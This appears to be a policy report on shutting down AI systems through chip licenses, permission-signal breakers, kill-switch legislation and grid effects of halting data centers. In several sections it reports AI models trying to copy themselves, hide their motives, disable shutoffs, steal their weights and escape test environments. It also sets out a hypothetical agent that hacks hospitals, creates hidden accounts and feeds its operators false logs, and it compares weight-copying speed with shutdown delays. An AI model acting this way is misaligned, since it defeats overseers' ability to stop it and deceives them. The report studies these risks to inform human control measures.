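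*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports on a RAND scheme in which a chip without a license drops to 1% of its normal performance. That would end most large training runs, but 100,000 chips at 1% still do the work of 1,000 chips, which could be enough to keep a trained model running. The review also warns that new hardware takes years to design and make, and that replacing the chips already in use takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a firmware update might add licenses to existing chips. Petrie, who has also proposed a firmware version, considers it quicker to deploy but more vulnerable to a physical attack on a single weak point.

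A chip whose license has run out still has power, so chip licenses alone do not produce a halted state. They do combine well with breakers, because Petrie's blocks start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers up. If someone closed the breakers without authority, the chips still could not calculate. However, the chips would also need new licenses after every blackout. A site without a UPS, where brief dips in the grid stop the GPUs many times a year, would need a quick way to get them.

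### Would anyone ever refuse to renew?

The most serious objection is that renewal would become a habit. With three shifts a day, supervisors who turned the key at every shift change would do it about 1,000 times a year, almost always with nothing wrong. After a few months, turning the key would show only that somebody was at the desk. Anyone who let the permission lapse would have to explain a very expensive outage, so even a worried supervisor would probably renew first and investigate later. Rosenfeld concedes that people might not foresee an emergency or might fail to follow the procedure. Nitzberg notes that people would have to decide when to act, possibly before they had all the information.

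Frequent renewals are a poor form of oversight, because a key holder cannot judge three times a day whether an AI model is safe. But the design is useful even if nobody thinks about the key. It stops the hall if the staff have fled, an attacker has locked them out of the control room, or someone has cut the control wires. It also ensures that the "off" position works when someone uses it, an assurance that an ordinary shunt-trip button does not provide.

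Owners could also separate the routine check from the decision to keep running. Shift staff would still turn the key to show that the site was staffed and the circuit worked. Each month, a different group would have to review specific evidence, such as recent security incidents and safety test results, and sign a longer-lasting permission. Without that signature, the shift key would stop working. With only twelve decisions a year, the group could consider each one carefully, and it could include someone whose pay did not depend on the hall.

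The monthly review could become a formality too. Occasional drills would help prevent this. The group would receive evidence that should lead it to refuse permission, and the hall would actually stop. Staff would also get practice at restarting, which would make a refusal seem less drastic. But a drill stops hours of computing, and an owner under competitive pressure would be tempted to skip it. To keep the group's decisions real, a regulator would probably have to require the drills and protect the people who refuse.

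## Whether a power cut would stop an AI system, and who could order it

If a key holder withdrew permission, every processor in that hall would lose power a few minutes later. The AI system running on them would stop unless it could continue somewhere else. Many commercial AI systems could, because their owners build them to survive the loss of a site.

### How a system can outlast its building

Companies that run large online services expect some servers to fail every day, so they use software that automatically moves the work to other servers, a process called *failover*. A load balancer divides users' requests among many servers and sends each one a short test message every few seconds. If a server doesn't answer several tests in a row, the load balancer directs new requests to the others. An orchestrator counts the running copies of the model and starts more on spare machines if there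 are too few. Both programs respond the same way whether the machines broke down or someone stopped them deliberately.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single power connection that someone could cut to stop them. Suppose a company serves a model from five equal sites, each at 70% of capacity. If someone cuts power to one site, the load on the other four rises to 87.5%, and most users notice nothing. If the sites had been at 85%, the remaining four would get more requests than they could handle, so answers would slow down and some users would see errors, but the model would keep running. To end the service, someone would have to cut power to all five sites.

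Copying a model takes little time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single storage drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transmit it in about 13 minutes. A company that serves the model from five sites keeps at least five copies, plus backups.

Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did. A recent Nvidia rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so any one of the 80 racks in the example hall could hold that model. Cutting power to the other 79 racks would end a training run but could leave the model answering requests. Colgan and colleagues point out, in their Brown University paper on cutting an AI system's electricity, that the sites able to run such a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it.

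An AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has two parts that may be in different buildings. The model chooses each action, and an ordinary program called a harness carries it out. Cutting power to the harness's building stops that agent, while shutting down the model everywhere it runs disables every agent that depends on it. But if an agent has installed software on other people's computers, that software can keep working without either part.

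### When halting one site is enough

| Situation | Would halting one site stop it? |
|---|---|
| A training run in one building | Yes, until someone restarts it from a checkpoint |
| A training run across several buildings | Not if the software lets the other buildings continue |
| An agent on known, rented racks, with no copy elsewhere | Yes |
| A commercial model served from several sites | No, though its developer can stop it at every site with software |
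| A model whose weights outsiders have stolen or downloaded | No |

A large training run is the easiest AI workload to stop with a power cut, because resuming it elsewhere would require a copy of the checkpoint and thousands of suitable, idle GPUs. That many GPUs would be hard to find quickly and even harder to hide.

To stop an agent, people have to detect the problem, decide to act and cut the power before the agent can set itself up elsewhere. In Strasbourg, the substation cut came 52 minutes after the order, about four times as long as it would take to copy the one-terabyte model. However, the agent would also need access to its own weights, which developers try to protect, and suitable chips to run them on.

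Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Cutting the power would probably not stop an agent that could move faster than people could find it and order a shutdown.

AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutoff, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. These attempts strengthen the case for keeping a shutoff's controls off the network, though they do not show that a model could keep itself running on hijacked machines.

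A fast switch also doesn't help people detect a problem sooner. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AI systems that become powerful so quickly that people notice too late. It recommends anticipating this and building cautiously, and says faster shutdown of servers or data centers is perhaps "a minor palliative".

### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order of escalation, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

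| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
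| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, or the building's landlord | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

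The first two steps already show weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring. Agents have also obtained and used accounts and passwords that their operators did not know about.

The permission-signal design belongs at step 4 because it works inside the facility and does not depend on the grid. It would help if the operator were unreachable, but not if the operator refused to shut down and kept renewing permission. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the companion website to the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centers that earn revenue. It cites incidents in which AI companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, and found reasons to dismiss each one instead of taking the models offline.

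Grid disconnection matters only when the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could fail: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the AI system has taken over the tools meant to control it, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. They warn that a capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

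The ladder therefore has the same weakness as two power paths that can fail from a shared cause. Suppose each of the first five steps fails in one incident out of ten. If the failures were independent, all five steps would fail in one incident out of 100,000. But if a capable system could defeat all five at once in just 1% of incidents, they would all fail in about one incident out of 100. The ladder would give much more protection than that only if the steps relied on different people and equipment.

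### An agent in rented racks

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable system running on identifiable hardware. They do not base their case on a threat to civilization, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in such an emergency.

In their scenario, a developer licenses the weights of an advanced model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the developer doesn't control the finished agent or its hardware, so step 3 fails.

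Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing, so nobody has a full list of its access and step 2 fails. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If the agent had no copy elsewhere, a cut at the row or rack would suit this case well, because it would stop the firm's machines and leave the other tenants' machines running. A cut at the utility feed would be worse. The building's generators would start and keep the firm's machines running, and if someone disabled the generators too, every tenant would lose power.

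The assumption that the agent has not moved is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. The hospitals and utilities it has broken into probably lack enough GPUs to run it, but an agent with money and verified accounts could rent some. The scenario makes the most sense if the agent cannot access its own weights. Investigators would have to check the firm's cloud accounts before they could conclude that cutting power to one building would stop the agent.

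### Why the law is slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. They identify five problems, including backup power, the difficulty of locating the agent's hardware, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Their analysis covers only authority inside the United States.

According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), the rules for the power grid were not written for situations in which someone urgently needs to disconnect an industrial facility because of what is happening inside it, or in which a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent might copy itself elsewhere during the case.

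If the company refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic way to force a shutdown, and cutting grid power a weak fallback at best. A court can order the operator to open its own breakers, which avoids the problem of backup power. But a judge would first have to be convinced by evidence that the danger is real, and the agent in the scenario has been falsifying the evidence.

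The federal government can restrict access to a model without cutting its power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order depends on the company obeying it, and would not stop a copy of a model that the company did not control.

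### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal AI shutdown bill on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to:

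- stop a model from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the model down.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

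The bill applies to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could revise these definitions every year.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a company to act in response to a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its actions from a monitor, and loss of control. It also includes unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

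The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill does not mention breakers, generators or any other part of a building's power supply. A company could comply entirely with software. DW, the German broadcaster, describes the proposed switch as a way to disable or throttle technical processes, not a physical switch. The provision closest to hardware is a possible limit on how much computing a model may use.

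The proposed shutdown is what engineers call "energize to trip", because the model would keep running until officials establish that an incident has occurred, issue an order and get the company to carry it out. The bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and it sets no deadline in hours for completing a shutdown.

The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, but a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day. The bill also allows the Attorney General to sue, and that threat would probably deter them more.

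The bill would help little in the rented-rack scenario. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from its agent, so the bill would not cover it. The bill might cover the developer for its own service, but an order to the developer could not stop an agent running on someone else's machines. The landlord can reach the breakers, but housing the machines is not enough to bring it under the bill.

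The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during a structured test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes incidents during such tests and covers only systems offered to others. It would probably not cover a model still in training, which is not yet offered to others, even though a site halt works best during a training run.

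In late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey among recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

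California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a shutoff mechanism, then revived the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026. The order followed several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend how the law could require a kill switch. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

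The order does not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. Five days after the order, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four outside advisers. It said one option under consideration was to make companies develop an emergency shutoff for "frontier models", the most advanced ones. Like the federal bill, that wording concerns the model. It does not specify whether a company would have to change anything in its buildings.

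A California requirement could also conflict with federal law. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal rules.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out that decision. The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act fairly well, because the Act sets out the consultation, appeal and penalties in detail but leaves the method of shutdown to later rules and the companies.

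### Different incidents need different shutoffs

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write one method into law. Feldgoise and colleagues describe possible interventions at several levels, from chips and buildings to software and communications networks. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

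If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's address, account or harness without interrupting other users. Cutting power to the building would be excessive and might not work, since failover could send the criminal's next request to another site. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader actions by different companies.

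Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to establish where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant shutoff and how to contact them. Officials also need a way to check that the shutdown worked, which for a power cut means confirming that the racks have no power and that the same activity has not resumed elsewhere. An authority could compile the contact list and agree on the checks before any incident, which would shorten the response at lower cost than new breakers.

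Companies are also trying to automate part of the response. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. The company uses AI to monitor its agents. An automated shutdown could happen much sooner than one ordered by a government, but it would work only if the monitor detected the problem and the agents couldn't disable the monitor.

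### The case against a mandatory shutoff

Opponents argue that a mandatory shutoff could cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this position and opens with an imagined AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. In that situation, the company could not use a software shutoff that needed those passwords, but the AI system, or anyone who stole the passwords from it, could.

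A central shutoff is an attractive target because it bypasses the redundancy that protects a service. To take down a model that runs at five sites, an attacker would normally have to disrupt all five, but a command that halts them together would make this much easier. Like an emergency power-off button, the shutoff would be a common cause of failure, but it could affect far more people. A hostile government could use it during a war, and a criminal could threaten to use it unless paid.

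An attacker might be able to cause a shutdown without breaking into the shutoff, by showing officials convincing false evidence of a loss of control so that they order it. An honest mistake would have the same effect. Hospitals, dispatchers or companies defending themselves against a cyberattack could then lose a service they depended on, as New York's subway passengers did in 2021.

A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* warns that if too few people held the power to order a shutdown, they could abuse it for political or commercial ends. Sharing that power among too many people might make it unusable in an emergency.

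### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that the danger has already arrived. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion article on Lieu's website, argues that federal safeguards would hold companies accountable without stopping them from developing useful products.

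These replies make a good case for acting soon, but they do not address the objection about attackers. The bill's design addresses it better, because the company, not the government, would control the shutdown and carry out the order. An attacker who forged an order would have to deceive the company's staff, who could call the department to check. Companies can also already stop their own services, so for many of them the bill would mostly add a duty to keep that ability working.

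The bill's graduated measures also reduce the harm from a mistaken order, since officials could slow a model or suspend certain accounts before shutting it down. Moving a hospital to an earlier version of the model would be much safer than leaving it without a model, if the earlier version was ready and did not have the same fault.

How sure officials should be of the danger before ordering a shutdown depends on what is at stake. Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost $50 million and prevent $5 billion in damage if the danger was real. On those numbers alone, the order is worth giving if the chance of real danger is above 1%, so up to 99 out of 100 such orders could reasonably be false alarms. The threshold would be much higher if patients could die because of the shutdown, so officials would need to know which services depend on the model before setting it.

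Offline breakers in each hall limit how much an attacker can shut down, because nobody can open them all with one stolen password. An attacker who cut the wires in one hall would stop only that hall, and failover would protect users if the company had spare capacity elsewhere. But separate breakers also slow a legitimate shutdown of a model that runs in many places, because people would have to act at every site. A company could use software to stop a model everywhere and keep the local breakers for any hall where the software no longer worked.

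## What a sudden halt does to the electricity grid

When staff halt a large AI site, its demand disappears from the grid within seconds, but the power plants supplying it keep running. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. A halt that protects people from an AI system could therefore cause problems for everyone else on the grid.

### Why losing a load speeds up the generators

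A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In North America, the current completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with this frequency. If a large load suddenly shuts off, the turbines driving the generators deliver more energy than the remaining customers use. The surplus speeds up the generators, and the frequency rises.

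The initial rate of change is

rate = Δ*P* × *f*₀ / (2 × *E*)

where Δ*P* is the lost load, *f*₀ is the normal frequency and *E* is the kinetic energy stored in all the spinning machines. The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so speeding up the machines by 1% takes 2% more energy.

Suppose a 1 GW site stops on a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, a plausible figure for Texas. The frequency starts to rise by 1 × 60 / (2 × 200), or 0.15 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 61.2 Hz in eight seconds. In practice, devices called governors start reducing the turbines' output within seconds, and the frequency levels off. But POWER Magazine points out that generators already at minimum output cannot go lower, so a halt is harder to absorb when demand is low.

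The voltage rises too, mostly near the site. Power lines lose some voltage when they carry heavy current, and operators connect capacitor banks to make up for it. When the load disappears, the capacitors are still connected and push the voltage above normal until an operator or an automatic device switches them off.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, around 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid without warning. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, traced the event in its *Incident Review* to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230,000-volt line. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the event happened in the area of Virginia that the utility Dominion Energy serves.

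Many line faults clear by themselves, so breakers at each end of a line automatically try to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and every attempt caused another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 0.07 seconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

The utility's equipment worked correctly, and the data centers disconnected themselves. Some had a control scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the whole load to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid, and it did not return for hours.

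The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled after about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC found that neither rise threatened the grid, but warned that the risk would increase as data centers grew. It recommended that grid operators:

- require computer models of how large loads respond to disturbances;
- study how much load a fault could remove, and what would follow;
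- take sensitive loads into account when setting breakers to reconnect automatically;
- watch for load losses that coincide with faults;
- limit how fast large loads may return.

The servers kept running on backup power, but the grid lost their demand just as it would in a halt, so the event is good evidence of what a halt would do. If anything, it overstates the danger, because a planned halt would normally happen while the grid was healthy, and the site's cooling would stay connected to it.

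### Larger losses since then

A similar event in the same area removed about 1,500 MW on February 17, 2025, according to PJM. The largest so far came on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled free of its sleeve on another 230,000-volt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. The line's breakers repeatedly cleared the fault and tried to reconnect, as in 2024.

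About 2,970 MW of data center load moved to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect 67 seconds later. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand PJM was serving. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports that sensors from Washington to Chicago detected the voltage disturbance. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

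In August, PJM said that the grid had not suffered significant reliability impacts. In November, when it asked federal regulators for new rules, PJM (2026) called the transfers "serious threats" to the grid's reliability and safety. The measurements fit the milder description better, since there was no blackout and the recovery took less than a third of the 30 minutes allowed. But the second wave is a warning, because one group of data centers left the grid as a result of another group leaving, and with more data centers in the area, others could have followed.

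Texas has a smaller grid with less room for such losses. According to *NOGRR Comments* (2026) by its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid is at risk of cascading outages if more than 3,200 MW of computing load in one area is liable to drop out during a voltage dip. In a cascading outage, each failure causes others. Companies have asked to connect more than 375,000 MW of computing load in Texas by 2030, over four times the state's current peak demand. Most of it will probably never be built, but less than 1% of it would be enough to exceed the threshold.

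Cryptocurrency mines cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Their demand suddenly fell by 100 to 400 MW in each of 25 events between late 2023 and early 2025. NERC (2026) separately reviewed how they respond to voltage dips.

### Rules that keep data centers connected

Grid operators want large loads to have better *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Texas was first to require it. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the state's utility commission approved the rule on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. Computing sites must stay connected through these voltages:

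| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may use less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its demand before the dip within two seconds after the voltage recovers. It must also stay on indefinitely at frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz, and for about five minutes somewhat outside that range.

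Industrial customers and cryptocurrency miners argued that ERCOT had no legal authority over electricity users, and the miners added that some sites would have to replace equipment. ERCOT replied that its duty to keep the grid reliable covers any serious risk. It also exempted sites that were already running, or far along in development, by November 14, 2025. The exemption makes the rule fairer to owners, but it means the sites that caused the earlier Texas events do not have to change.

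If an AI site fails to ride through a grid disturbance and its operation poses an imminent risk, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can already order it off the grid until its owner proves that it can meet the ride-through requirements and ERCOT approves its return. ERCOT can use this power only to protect the grid, and the site could keep its computers running on its own generators.

Federal rules are further behind. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) told grid companies to address the risks from computing loads, but it carried no penalties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then stopped relying on voluntary timelines. Its July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until December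 31 to submit binding standards.

The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards cover matters such as studies and modeling data. Wharton expects NERC's minimum ride-through requirements in 2027, and a draft NERC paper recommends basing them on the Texas rule, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

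PJM's proposal would impose ride-through requirements from January 16, 2027. Unlike in Texas, they would also apply to existing sites, which would have a year to comply. PJM plans to later develop limits on how fast large loads may change their demand.

These rules affect both kinds of AI site in this report. At a site without a UPS, like Microsoft's near Atlanta, a half-second dip could shut down the GPUs, which could not restart within two seconds. A new site of that design in Texas would need enough stored energy to bridge the dip. The storage would delay a halt by only a few seconds.

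At a site with a permission signal, the control circuit's battery would keep the breakers closed during a dip. The owner would still have a legal problem if permission lapsed during a frequency disturbance, because the Texas frequency rule exempts sites shedding load for the grid or providing a paid grid service, but not sites that stop for some other safety reason. A government that wanted AI sites to halt on command should add an exemption for safety stops.

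### Rules that make data centers let go

Other rules require large loads to leave the grid when electricity runs short. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers loads of at least 75 MW that connect after 2025. These loads must have equipment that lets grid operators cut their demand when the operators would otherwise have to black out other customers. During an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with backup generators to use them or to reduce demand. The law is in force, and the state's utility commission began writing the detailed rules in 2025.

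Senate Bill 6 and the ride-through rule apply to opposite problems. In a shortage, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls, so removing a load helps. After a short line fault, there is usually enough generation, so removing a load creates a surplus. A site can obey both rules if it ignores brief dips and responds to orders, which is why the ride-through rule exempts load shedding.

PJM has had less success with compulsory cuts. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of its plan to curtail large loads that lack matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM has an emergency procedure for backup generators. On July 2, 2026, during a heatwave, it warned large customers in three areas that they might have to be ready to switch to their own generators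 within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, reports that PJM did not use the procedure during the heatwave.

Senate Bill 6 probably comes closer than any AI law to requiring a physical off switch at new AI sites, but it would stop the computers only at sites without backup power.

### Trials of AI clusters that cut their power

AI operators have also tested whether they can reduce electricity demand by doing less computing. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI ran a trial in Phoenix with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility. Software lowered the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% over about 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. Users had labeled their jobs by how much delay they could accept, and the software slowed or paused the flexible ones within those limits. Google did something similar in 2024, reducing the power used for machine learning during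 three grid events for the public utility in Omaha.

The Phoenix cluster probably drew about 0.3 MW, so a gigawatt site is more than 3,000 times as large. The trial also cut power by only a quarter. But it does show that software can smoothly reduce an AI cluster's power without losing the work, and a halt designed to avoid disrupting the grid would start the same way.

### How fast a gigawatt site could halt

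A single gigawatt site could probably stop all at once on either the eastern or the Texas grid without causing a blackout. In the Virginia events, the eastern grid's frequency rose by roughly 0.03 Hz for each gigawatt lost, and one gigawatt is less than a third of ERCOT's danger point. This conclusion assumes that the grid is healthy and that the local network can handle the jump in voltage, which the utility would have to study for each site. On a small grid with 20 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, however, the frequency would start to rise by 1.5 Hz per second, and the governors would have less than a second to respond before it passed 61.2 Hz.

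Ramping down over about three minutes would be considerably safer. A 1 GW halt would then remove less than 6 MW per second. In July 2026, operators and automatic devices took about three and a half minutes after the first loss to finish switching the equipment that lowered the voltage. The permission-signal design already allows three minutes between the warning and when the breakers open.

Opening the breakers one hall at a time might not produce a smooth ramp, because stopping one hall during a synchronous training run idles the GPUs in all the others, and the whole site's demand drops at once. The software would have to lower the power gradually in every hall, if necessary by giving idle GPUs meaningless work, as Microsoft does to smooth its power swings. Batteries could also smooth the drop by charging as the GPUs stop.

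Taking three minutes to ramp down the power matters little when people have spent an hour deciding whether to act, but it could matter a lot if an AI system is copying itself to another site. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry nearly a quarter of a one-terabyte model, and a link ten times faster could carry all of it. Staff should therefore disconnect the network first, which has almost no immediate effect on the grid, and then ramp down the power. The emergency button in a single hall needs no ramp, because a sudden 10 MW drop in demand would barely affect the grid.

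If the AI system has taken over the software that controls the ramp, staff would have to open all the breakers together. That is a reasonable risk for one site, but four sites of a gigawatt each halting together in Texas would exceed ERCOT's danger point, so an authority that ordered a wider shutdown should stagger it. PJM needed nine minutes to recover from losing 3,800 MW, which suggests leaving about ten minutes between gigawatt sites on the same grid. The risk to the grid is another reason to stagger the renewal deadlines for permission signals and to avoid connecting many sites to a single remote link.

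## What the design would cost

A permission signal would add at most about half a percent to the cost of a large AI site. Its main cost would come later, when expensive processors sit idle because of a false trip, a test or a deliberate halt.

### Breakers, coils and wiring

The example hall needs 32 undervoltage releases, the coils that hold its row breakers closed. The breakers have to be large because each row draws 1.25 MW, close to the 1.36 MW per row that Microsoft gives for its Fairwater sites.

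Distributors publish prices for coils that fit such breakers. ZenSupply's *Eaton Magnum undervoltage release, Magnum, Universal, 208-250 Vac/dc, MTDUVR230V* lists a time-delay version at $1,374, and Platt's *Undervoltage Release Mechanism, 110 -127VAC, Magnum/IZM* lists an ordinary one at $1,969. Steiner Electric's *Schneider Electric LV833670SP MN Undervoltage release* lists a coil for another manufacturer's breakers at $1,581. At about $1,650 each, the hall's 32 coils would cost $53,000.

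The other prices in the table are assumptions. A refit costs more because electricians have to run cable through finished rooms and work around live equipment.

| Item for a 10 MW hall | New hall | Refit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 undervoltage releases | $53,000 | $53,000 | Distributors' prices |
| Fitting the releases | $32,000 | $96,000 | Assumed $1,000 or $3,000 each |
| Timers, receivers and relays for three channels | $90,000 | $90,000 | Assumed |
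| Control cable | $40,000 | $120,000 | Assumed |
| Battery supply, event recorder, alarms and locks | $60,000 | $60,000 | Assumed |
| Engineering and acceptance tests | $200,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $475,000 | $719,000 | |
| Total per megawatt | $48,000 | $72,000 | |

The totals apply to a hall that already has two breakers in series on each row supply. A hall with only one per supply would need 16 more breakers. If each cost $40,000 in a new hall and $80,000 in a refit, the totals would rise to about $112,000 and $200,000 per megawatt.

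The assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, but the conclusion would still hold. Microsoft's Atlanta site cost about $38 million per megawatt, so even the most expensive refit would add only 0.5%. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports construction costs of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips. The same refit would add about 2% to the cost of the cheapest of those buildings. The cost of breakers is the least certain, because switchgear prices rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026.

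Atlanta would need fewer coils per megawatt, because its GPUs have only one power path. If all 636 MW went to rows of 1,360 kilowatts, the site would have about 470 rows. With two breakers per row, it would need about 940 coils, costing about $1.6 million.

### What an hour of idle computing costs

If *C* is a site's capital cost and *L* is the number of years the equipment stays useful, the capital cost of an idle hour is

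*C* / (8,760 × *L*)

Epoch AI's estimate of $24.1 billion for Atlanta, spread over five years, comes to about $550,000 an hour for the whole site, or $870 an hour for each megawatt. A six-hour stop idles about $3.3 million of capital. It lasts 0.07% of a year, which is nearly seven times the yearly downtime that Microsoft's four-nines figure for the site allows.

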